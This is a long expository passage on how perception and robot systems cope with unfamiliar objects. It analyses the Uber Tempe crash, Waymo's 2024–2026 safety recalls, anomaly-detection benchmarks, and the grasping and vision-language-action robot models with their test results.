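A learned map can also miss an unfamiliar object, because a camera network learns from examples what occupied space looks like, whereas a laser grid counts returns. Zhang and colleagues show a street scene to which an image generator has added clothing. An earlier network, SGN, predicted only a few scattered occupied cells where the clothing was. An occupancy network's output needs no list of kinds, but its accuracy can still depend on which kinds were in its training data.

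### Motion without labels at Tempe

A map of moving cells should have shown Herzberg's movement after half a second of scans. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's account, she walked about 9 m in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m/s. In a map with 20 cm cells, she would have moved one cell every eighth of a second, which one scan could not have shown reliably, and four cells to the right in half a second.

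Suppose the system had measured this motion by 4.2 seconds before impact, one second after the lidar first detected her:

1. At 1.6 m/s, she would walk another 6.7 m in 4.2 seconds, which would put her in the car's lane.
2. The car was about 80 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, so it would arrive at the same time.
3. To stop within 80 m, it needed to slow by 20² / (2 × 80) = 2.5 m/s².

That is well below the 7 m/s² that counted as an emergency, so the system would not have suppressed the braking. Even with its brakes building up slowly, the car could stop in about 42 m, so it could have started braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

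This calculation assumes that the sensors could measure her motion well. The radar estimated her speed when it first detected her, but radar measures speed directly only along the line of sight, and she was walking almost at right angles to it. The lidar was working near the limit of its range, where few pulses hit a person. The system's label for her changed often, which suggests that the data were hard to interpret, so estimates of each cell's motion might also have been unstable.

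Uber also didn't need an occupancy grid to use this information, because its system already calculated the speed and heading of the objects it tracked. The system could have made much the same prediction if it had kept Herzberg's earlier positions when it changed her label. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions in such cases. The Tempe crash is therefore better evidence against letting a label override measured motion than against using labels at all.

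Labels can also correct predictions based on motion alone. People often walk towards a kerb and stop there. A program that extends every movement in a straight line would predict that they will all step into the road, and the car would keep slowing down for them. If the program also labels them as pedestrians at a kerb, it can treat a stop as more likely. A reasonable compromise is to let the label adjust the prediction, but to rely on the measured motion when the label is uncertain or keeps changing.

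### Flagging unknown obstacles

A map of occupied cells lets a car avoid an obstacle without flagging it as unknown. Flagging it can still help, because an unfamiliar object may move unexpectedly or need more room. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) present OccOoD, a system that predicts a labelled map from a camera image and gives each occupied cell an anomaly score.

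OccOoD calculates the score in two ways. For compact things such as cars and people, it compares the cell's raw class scores with the average for all cells with the same label, and the cell gets a high score if its vector of class scores points in a different direction from the average. For large regions such as road and vegetation, it uses entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many labels. Cells that the network predicts to be empty get the lowest possible score, so the system cannot flag an object that the network has mistaken for empty space.

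Few real pictures of strange obstacles have three-dimensional labels, so the researchers made synthetic ones. They used an image generator to add objects from 26 categories to street photographs, then estimated each object's distance and placed it in the map. Three people checked more than 30,000 pictures and rejected those that were implausible or showed nothing strange, such as a wheeled bin beside a pavement. The main test, VAA-KITTI, contains 500 of these pictures.

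OccOoD got an AUROC of 65.50% on this test, where guessing would get 50%. The AUROC here compares the anomaly scores of single cells, not of whole pictures.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when unknown objects are rare. Suppose a map has 100,000 occupied cells and an unknown box fills 100 of them. A detector flags 80 of the box's cells and 1% of the others, which is 999 cells. Two further measures describe the result:

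- *Recall* is the share of the box's cells that the detector flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of the flagged cells that belong to the box: 80 / (80 + 999) = 7.4%.

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten of the flags are wrong. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses scores roughly the share of cells that are unknown.

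OccOoD's AUPRC was 31.83% with an allowed position error of up to 1.2 m, 23.48% with 1 m and 17.15% with 0.8 m. The allowance is sensible for testing whether the system detected anything, but 1.2 m can be the difference between an obstacle in the car's path and one beside it.

In a street scene that the researchers filmed, the map labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle, but the box's anomaly score was high. Another network often labelled animals and rubbish bags as bicycles or motorcycles with high confidence. A car that predicted a bicycle's path for a rubbish bag would repeat part of the mistake at Tempe.

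ProOOD, the same group's later system, stores a typical set of internal features for each kind of object, which it calls a prototype. It uses the prototypes to fill in hidden parts of the map and to strengthen rare labels, so that these attract fewer unknown objects. A cell gets a high anomaly score if it differs from the prototype for its label, from other cells with that label in the same scene, or in its pattern of class scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems:

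| Test set | Unknown objects | AUPRC within 1.2 m, OccOoD | AUPRC within 1.2 m, ProOOD | AUROC, OccOoD | AUROC, ProOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | Generated | 23.42% | 62.65% | 61.96% | 64.31% |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | Generated | 54.35% | 57.50% | 47.84% | 46.91% |
| VAA-STU | Real | 11.39% | 24.21% | 65.37% | 62.11% |

The improvement on VAA-KITTI is large, although ProOOD's developers got only 23.42% when they reran OccOoD, below the published 31.83%. On the real objects, which matter most, ProOOD doubled the AUPRC but reached only 24.21%, and its AUROC fell. On VAA-KITTI-360 both systems have an AUROC below 50%, so an ordinary cell is more likely to score higher than an unknown one. They can still have a fair AUPRC if the cells with the highest scores are mostly unknown objects.

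Detectors that mark unknown obstacles in ordinary images, without placing them in a three-dimensional map, do much better. Li and colleagues list five datasets of road images for testing them. One of these, SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021), has a section on obstacles such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. Thresholding the softmax probability achieves an AUPRC of about 16% on that section, while several methods from 2023 and 2024 achieved more than 90%.

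This task is easier in some ways. The obstacle section counts only pixels on the road, so a false alarm in a tree does not affect the score, and the detector does not have to estimate the obstacle's distance. Many of the best methods also train on pictures with unrelated objects pasted in, so they learn something about what an obstacle looks like. Because the score counts pixels, a large obstacle nearby contributes far more than a small one in the distance, although the distant one is the one a fast car still has time to avoid.

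### Missed obstacles and needless braking

Every detector needs a threshold, and moving it exchanges one kind of error for another. If p is the probability that an obstacle is real, a car should brake when the expected harm of not braking is greater:

p × harm of a collision > (1 − p) × harm of needless braking

If a collision is 999 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake whenever p is above 0.1%. But a car that checks its surroundings ten times a second does so 36,000 times an hour, so if only 0.1% of these checks produced a false alarm that made it brake, it would brake needlessly 36 times an hour.

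Needless braking can also injure people. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms, but they show that drivers may not be ready for what an automated car ahead of them does.

A designer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more readings, as in the occupancy grid. Three readings at ten scans per second take 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 6 m. Uber's one-second suppression also accepted a delay to reduce false alarms, but the delay was much longer. Waiting is also less effective than it seems if the readings share a cause of error, because a reflection that causes a false reading in one scan may well cause another in the next.

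Slowing gently, however, is less dangerous than an emergency stop, so a car can do it on weaker evidence and brake harder if the evidence grows. At Tempe, an early deceleration of 2.5 m/s² would have been enough, and if the alarm had proved false, the car would have lost only a few seconds.

Uber reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from that speed and 29 m from 45 mph, not counting the distance it travels while braking force builds up. The slower car can collect more readings before it has to decide whether to brake, so Uber's result does not show that the change would have been as harmless at the speed of the crash.

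## Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, whereas Uber's car at Tempe was experimental and had an employee behind the wheel. By late 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and gave about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

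A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The report counts as a recall even if no car goes back to a workshop. Waymo owns all its cars and usually just sends them new software. The table lists eight of its recalls:

| Filed | Recall | Vehicles | What happened | What seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
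| February 2024 | 24E-013 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Predicting motion |
| June 2024 | 24E-049 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Judging harm |
| May 2025 | 25E-034 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains and gates 16 times | Registering, or responding |
| December 2025 | 25E-084 | 3,067 | Cars drove on past stopped school buses | Ranking one rule above another |
| May 2026 | 26E-026 | 3,791 | A car entered a flooded lane | Judging whether a surface is drivable |
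| June 2026 | 26E-035 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway work zones 13 times | Reading a rule, or ranking it |
| November 2026 | 26E-086 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | Reading a rule |
| November 2026 | 26E-087 | 4,488 | A car stopped for a police officer, then drove on and crashed | Remembering an instruction |

The vehicle numbers mostly reflect how fast the fleet grew, since each recall covered every car with the affected software. The last column is an interpretation, because Waymo describes each defect in a few sentences and, in the six filings up to June 2026, left the cause blank or marked it "not reported".

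### A pickup, a pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that left part of it in the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

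According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo did not explain the error further, but one possible cause is an assumption that vehicles travel along their own length. If a pickup moved at 20 mph while turned 20 degrees from its direction of travel, a program with that assumption would expect it to drift sideways at about 3 m/s and leave the lane in little more than a second. The pickup would not actually drift, because the tow truck determines its path. As at Tempe, a prediction based on measured motion would have been more accurate.

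Both trucks were familiar kinds of object, and only their arrangement was unusual. The second collision also shows a weakness of fleets, since two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, while two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently.

In May 2024, also in Phoenix, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

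- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

So the system had detected the pole, and a rubbish bin beside it might have prevented the crash. Waymo did not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake for every drifting plastic bag. But if the estimate is wrong, the car can detect an obstacle and still drive into it. A pole's outline doesn't show whether it is wood or foam, which is the same difficulty as with the empty box and the concrete block.

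Chains are harder to detect. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 5 cm at 30 m, so a level chain 1 cm thick can hang between two beams. The gap shrinks to 1 cm only within about 6 m. But Waymo's cars also carry cameras and radar, and poor sensing may not explain every case. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed its 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded, but did not say how many belonged to each group. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 that also covered other incidents. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, NHTSA officials wrote that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

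Poles, chains and gates are everyday objects that Waymo's engineers surely knew about, so these collisions are poor evidence that machines fail on new kinds of object. They do show that knowing about a kind of object is not enough to respond to it suitably.

### Standing water

Flooded roads are a hard case for the argument that a system can handle unfamiliar things by describing their surfaces. Still water is flat, level and about as high as the road, so a flooded lane may be the smoothest ground in view, and an occupancy map would mark the space above it as free. But whether a car can drive through safely depends on the depth, and 5 cm of water can have the same surface as 60 cm.

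Water also makes the surface hard to measure. The beam from a lidar mounted 2 m above the road hits a puddle 30 m away at an angle of about 4 degrees. At that angle, smooth water reflects roughly two-thirds of the light away from the car and most of the rest goes into the water, so few pulses come back directly. Some may bounce off the water, hit a wall beyond it and return the same way, which makes the wall seem to lie below the road. Cameras have a similar problem because they record reflections of the sky and buildings.

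On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. In terms of the four tests, the system registered the water and flagged a possible danger, but it did not act suitably.

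Slowing down helps less with a flood than with an ordinary obstacle, since going closer does not reveal how deep the water is.

A car with an accurate map could in principle calculate the water's depth without detecting the bottom, because still water is level. If the edge of the water meets the road at a height of 100.0 m and the lowest part of the road is mapped at 99.4 m, the water there is 60 cm deep. The calculation relies on a general fact about liquids, so it would work on any mapped road unless the water is flowing fast or has washed the road away.

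As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

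### Cones, patrol cars and hand signals

A row of traffic cones closes a lane but leaves most of it empty, so a car that only looked for free space would find plenty between the cones. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the defect, that the system failed to recognise the work zone or that it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that entered a work zone in May, told CBS News that it sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

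Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported from the new filings that Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reported that the last three entries came after Waymo had restricted the system's operation on 6 November to prevent such entries.

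On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" and cited two incidents. On 5 November three cars had entered a work zone on US Route 101, and the next day a car in San Francisco had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too. It filed both November recalls on the 19th and was still working on a remedy for how its cars handle closed lanes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

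The patrol cars are the nearest thing in this record to a new kind of situation. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a *traffic break*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead. He had never heard of the practice when he moved to California, and the first one he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind. He did not need a category for traffic breaks, because he knew what police cars are for and could guess that he wasn't meant to pass this one. The Waymo car presumably detected the patrol cars well enough to steer around them, but treated them as slow traffic.

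The other November recall concerns an officer's hand signal. On 8 May 2026 an officer at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction seemed clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that the system had recognised the signal correctly but did not retain it while the officer was out of view. Uber's system had also discarded information it still needed. Tiền Phong adds that Waymo linked no other collision to the defect.

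The school-bus recall shows how two reasonable rules can conflict. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it improved how the software predicted what other road users intended. After that, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room. The cars had detected the buses and begun to obey the rule to stop before the other rule overrode it. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

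### Stopping when in doubt

When a Waymo car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can stop and ask a remote worker for help. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software had a rule to treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. But many cars stopped and stayed there, and the remote staff could not keep up with the requests. GSMinfo reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand, and an ambulance held up for 40 minutes.

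Turing's example of the faulty traffic lights applies here almost literally. Stopping by default is usually harmless for a single car, but much less so when hundreds of cars do it at once. Asking a human for help works only if most of the cars don't need it at the same moment.

### What the fixes changed

If each repair covers only the situation that prompted it, Waymo is adding to a list of specified situations, and the old argument about fixed specifications implies that another unlisted one will follow. The filings give only partial evidence of whether the repairs are this narrow, because they describe what the updates were for but seldom how they worked.

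Waymo made two changes after the utility pole crash. It updated its software to respond better to poles and "pole-like permanent objects", a category defined by shape that includes bollards and posts nobody has listed. It also added hard road edges to its maps near such objects. These edges help only where mapmakers have added them, and would not protect a car from a pole put up after the map was updated.

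Waymo's school-bus fix was meant to stop the software from prioritizing keeping out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The fix looks like an exception for one kind of vehicle, and it may not have fully worked even for that kind. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after the fix. Six months after the fix, the software was also putting avoidance of freeway hazards ahead of staying out of closed lanes. In both cases, a legitimate aim overrode a rule that should have come first.

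The June repair for work zones was meant to make the cars better at recognising the zones and to slow them down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down under uncertainty is a more general response because it does not depend on recognising a particular arrangement of cones. The autumn incidents show that it was not enough. For floods and closed lanes, Waymo then restricted where the cars could go, which reduces the range of situations they face without making the system better at handling them.

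None of the later recalls concerns towed vehicles, poles or chains, so those repairs may have held. The repeated failures involve rules and customs, which a description of surfaces does not contain. But Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Its cars therefore met far more freeway closures in 2026 than before, which may explain some of the apparent shift from obstacles to rules.

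### Miles driven and crash rates

A list of recalls does not show how often the failures happen. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The best peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

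The 16 known collisions with chains and gates happened over roughly the same distance, or about one every 3.5 million miles. An average American driver would take about 250 years to drive that far. Nobody knows how often people hit chains, since few would report it.

The researchers had an obvious interest in the result, but peer review and public crash reports make it harder to dismiss. Waymo has since claimed larger reductions, including 95% fewer serious crashes, a company figure cited by Rivers. Outside evidence is less detailed but points the same way. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reports that its own analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles, even though the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as Waymo added cars.

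Waymo's record is too short to establish its rate of deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of average driving would lead to only one or two deaths. But there have been injuries. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

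Judged by the total number of serious accidents, which is Rapaport's standard, Waymo's cars seem to be doing better than people on city streets, though they make mistakes that few people would. The peer-reviewed comparison ended before the public freeway service began, so it cannot support the same conclusion for freeways. Crash rates also leave out most of the incidents in the 2026 recalls. If a car drives through a closed lane at speed and hits nothing, only its miles are included in the crash rate, even if workers had just stepped out of the lane.

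## Robots that pick up objects they have never handled

Waymo's later recalls mostly concern rules and customs, which matter much less to a robot arm clearing a table. The arm can pick up an unfamiliar object without knowing its name, but it needs a place to hold it. Grasping therefore directly tests the argument from shared parts. If new kinds of object mostly have familiar places to hold, such as rims, handles and narrow middles, a robot that has learned these from a few kinds should be able to lift many others.

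### Learning where to hold

Many early grasping programs stored a three-dimensional model of each object, with good grasps marked on it. The robot had to recognise the object, work out how it was lying, and look up a grasp. Saxena, Driemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *Robotic Grasping of Novel Objects*, trained a program to find a place to hold directly from pictures, without a model of the object. It worked roughly as follows:

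1. The researchers generated artificial pictures of five kinds of object (martini glasses, mugs, erasers, books and pencils) and marked where to hold each one.
2. For each small patch of a picture, the program measured edges, texture and colour, both in the patch and around it.
3. It learned a weight for each measurement, and converted the weighted sum s into a probability that the patch was a good place to hold, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).
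4. The robot photographed a real object from two or more positions, found the best patch in each picture, and calculated the patch's position in space from the difference between the views.

The program learned from pencils to hold long, thin objects near the middle, which also works for a screwdriver. In the fuller 2008 version of the paper, the arm picked up objects similar to the training ones 90% of the time, and other objects, such as keys, staplers and rolls of duct tape, 88% of the time. The team made only a few attempts with each object, so the two-point difference means little. Stanford's *Robotic Grasping in Cluttered Environments*, a page of the group's videos and papers, shows the arm lifting unfamiliar objects without human help.

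*Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) used a depth image, which records the distance to each visible point, much like Marr's 2½-D sketch. The program looks for pairs of points where two jaws could press from opposite sides. Friction limits which pairs will hold. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the line between the points can be at most arctan 0.6, or 31 degrees, from perpendicular to each surface. The jaws can therefore hold an upright cone whose sides lean 20 degrees from vertical, but would slide off one whose sides lean 40 degrees.

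A neural network then estimates, for each candidate grasp,

Q(grasp, image) = probability that the grasp succeeds, given the depth image

and the robot tries the grasp with the highest Q that it can reach without hitting the table. The researchers trained the network on 6.7 million simulated examples made from 1,500 object models. A physics calculation labelled each grasp as good or bad, allowing for small errors in the gripper's position and in the estimate of friction, so nobody had to label pictures by hand.

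Mahler and colleagues compared this with the older approach of matching the object to a stored model and with a simple rule that preferred grasps near the object's centre. They counted a grasp as a success if the robot still held the object after lifting, moving and shaking it.

| Method | Known objects, 80 trials | New objects, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a stored model | 95% | 52% |
| Score grasps with the network | 93% | 80% |
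| Grip near the centre | 70% | 60% |

Matching to a stored model worked best on known objects and worst on new ones, as one would expect from the argument about the fixed list. The network's performance dropped far less on new objects. The comparison is imperfect because the network in the first column had extra training on the eight known objects. The researchers had also chosen those objects for their awkward shapes, while the ten new objects were household items similar to some of the 1,500 models.

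The network's estimates were also useful as warnings. It gave 29 of the 50 grasps on new objects a better than even chance of success, and all 29 succeeded. Only 11 of the other 21 did. When an estimate is low, a robot could first push the object into a better position. A low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the object is of a new kind, since a familiar object in an awkward position can also get one.

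In a further 100 trials with 40 household objects, a robot using an improved search for grasps succeeded 94% of the time. These results are old, but they show that a robot in 2017 could handle many objects that had not been specified in advance, without identifying any of them.

### Transparent, floppy and heavy objects

The network can only judge the shape that the sensor records. Many depth cameras project a pattern of infrared light and measure how it comes back. Much of that light passes through clear glass, so these cameras can miss a tumbler. Mahler and colleagues found that their sensor also sometimes missed thin parts of objects, so the network treated the space those parts filled as empty. Ordinary cameras can help, because glass still has visible edges and highlights. Saxena and colleagues' robot arm, which used ordinary pictures, picked up a translucent box.

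Floppy objects change shape when the robot touches them, so the image taken beforehand soon becomes inaccurate. This matters little when picking up a washcloth, one of Mahler and colleagues' 40 objects, because the robot can grip almost any fold. An inaccurate image is a bigger problem when folding the cloth, since each movement changes its shape again, or when lifting an open bag of rice without spilling it.

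Weight does not show in a depth image at all. Two jaws can hold an object by friction only if

weight ≤ 2 × friction coefficient × squeezing force

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two jaws squeezing with 3 newtons can hold a weight of up to 3 newtons. An empty drink can weighs about 0.15 newtons and a full one about 3.4, so the same grasp would lift the empty can and drop the full one. Squeezing harder would hold the full can but might crush the empty one. The distribution of weight also matters, because a hammer held at the end of its handle may twist out of the jaws. Dex-Net's simulation gave every object a mass of 1 kg at the centre of its bounding box, and the real test objects all weighed under 250 g. A robot can compensate for not knowing an object's weight or balance by feeling for slip as it lifts, but then it is learning about the object by handling it.

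### Robots trained on web pictures and text

A grasp planner cannot follow an instruction such as "pick up the octopus toy", because it cannot identify which object is the octopus. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) adds this ability. Developers start with a network trained on web pictures and text to answer questions about images, then train it further to output robot movements.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, introduced the term and built an early example at Google DeepMind. They wrote each movement as a short string of numbers, which the network learned to produce in the same way as words:

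1. One number says whether the task is finished. Three give the hand's change of position, three its rotation, and one how far the gripper opens.
2. Each of these except the first can take 256 values. If the sideways range were 10 cm in either direction, each step would be about 0.8 mm.
3. The network receives a camera picture and an instruction, outputs the numbers, and gets a new picture after the robot has moved. The largest version did this one to three times a second.

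The robot data came from 13 robots that people had operated in an office kitchen over 17 months. The researchers mixed these examples with the original web data, so that the network would not forget what it had learned from the web. They then ran about 6,000 trials in all, and compared two versions of RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model that had learned from the same robot data but did not start from a web-trained network:

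| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, 55 billion parameters | RT-2, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| New objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71% | 96% | 75% |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9% | 48% | 71% |
| New surroundings, a kitchen sink | 26% | 63% | 36% |
| New surroundings, an office desk | 14% | 35% | 33% |
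| Average of the six new conditions | 32% | 62% | 62% |

Web training made no difference to success on familiar tasks but roughly doubled it in new conditions. With the harder new objects, which included an egg separator, a chew toy and the octopus, RT-2's success rate was 17 to 29 percentage points lower than on familiar tasks. At the office desk, it was 56 to 60 points lower. So new surroundings seem to have reduced success more than new objects did, although the tests did not completely separate the two. The desk had unfamiliar objects, such as a stapler, and so did the harder backgrounds.

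The objects were "new" only in a limited sense, as with CLIP's zero-shot scores. They were absent from the robot data, but the web data probably included pictures of octopus toys. The 12-billion-parameter version had also trained on robot pictures resembling some of the test scenes, though without the movements.

### Homes absent from training

RT-2's robots worked mostly in one kitchen, but the American company Physical Intelligence later trained a model on data from many homes. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot with two arms that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. Given an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", the model first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup", and then produces the movements for it. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a short stretch of continuous movement, which lets it send the robot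 50 commands a second.

The researchers had about 400 hours of data from robots of this type, collected in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including stationary arms, laboratory robots and web pictures.

Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes that were absent from the training data. Its tasks were to put things in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, with 10 trials of each task in each home. The score was the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. They report that the robot consistently succeeded on a variety of tasks in each home. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

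To measure how much performance drops in an unfamiliar room, researchers trained models on data from between 3 and 104 places and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with the number of places, even though every model trained on the same number of examples. The model trained on all 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves, so by this measure the drop had almost disappeared, at least for these tasks.

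In a separate experiment the robot had to pick out a named object and put it in the right place. Physical Intelligence gives the success rates with different parts of the training data removed:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unseen kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| No stationary robots in homes | 57% | 31% |

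Unfamiliarity is unlikely to make objects easier to handle, so the 94% probably reflects an easier set of objects, or chance. The comparison down each column is more informative. Removing the web data hardly affected the score on familiar kinds but lowered it by 20 points on unseen ones. Removing the stationary robots' data lowered the score on unseen kinds by 63 points, which suggests that experience of handling many other things in many homes mattered even more than pictures.

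Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics, based on its Gemini 2.0 model, in March 2025. The company separately tested changes to the scene, to the wording of the instruction, and to the objects or their positions. It reported that, on average, Gemini Robotics more than doubled the performance of other leading vision-language-action models. But the company ran these tests itself, and one of the rival models was its own reimplementation of π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence.

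Physical Intelligence has released several of its models, so outside researchers have been able to do some testing. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a version of π0 in their own laboratory, with objects, instructions and camera positions they chose themselves. A developer may not choose these as freely in its own tests. Over more than 300 trials, the model completed on average about 42% of each task.

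### Changing one thing at a time

Real rooms differ in many ways at once, so researchers often use simulators to find out which differences matter. LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, originally tested models in scenes almost identical to their training scenes, and the best models scored above 90%. Two research groups published harder versions in 2025.

LIBERO-Plus separately varies the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting posture, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Modest changes to the viewpoint or starting posture reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Changes in wording had little effect because, as further tests showed, the models mostly ignored the instruction.

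LIBERO-PRO similarly found that models scoring above 90% on the original tasks fell to zero under some of its changes. When the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, the models went on making the same grasping movements. They had apparently memorised a path through space rather than learned where to hold an object. This is partly because developers train models for LIBERO on a few demonstrations of each task in nearly the same scene. Black and colleagues' model, which trained in about 100 homes, had less opportunity to succeed by memorising.

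*Colosseum V2* (2026) includes a good test for models that ignore their instructions. Four of its 19 changes replace the instruction with a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random English words, or nothing. A model that does equally well with all four is evidently not using the words. *CofactVLA* (2026) tests for the same weakness on the visual side, for example by surrounding a red apple with objects of a similar colour or kind.

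The most damaging change differs between models. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its own model's weakest results on LIBERO-Plus were 53.5% with extreme lighting and 55.6% with unfamiliar table textures. These changes do not alter the object or its position, so they would not affect a program that used an accurate depth image, but a VLA that works from colour images can lose track of a familiar object because the lighting has changed.

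Testing one change at a time can also make a model look more robust than it is. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which a model worked under each change alone but failed when several occurred together, as they usually do when a robot moves to a new home. Small losses adding up would explain some of this, but the changes may also interact, as the parts did in the toy case with a and b.

Training on deliberately altered examples seems to help. In *PerturBot* (2026), a version of π0.5 with ordinary further training succeeded in 42% of trials (±14 points). Adding any two of three special kinds of training raised this to 64–68%. These figures are not comparable with Physical Intelligence's 94%, because the tasks were different, but they show how much a model's success rate can depend on who sets the test.

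### Known skills and new skills

Almost all of these successes involve a new object and a familiar skill. RT-2 could lift an egg separator because lifting one is much like lifting a cup. The web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements, and Brohan and colleagues did not expect it to. RT-2 did badly at wiping with a towel, folding, using tools, and even holding an object by a particular part, such as its handle.

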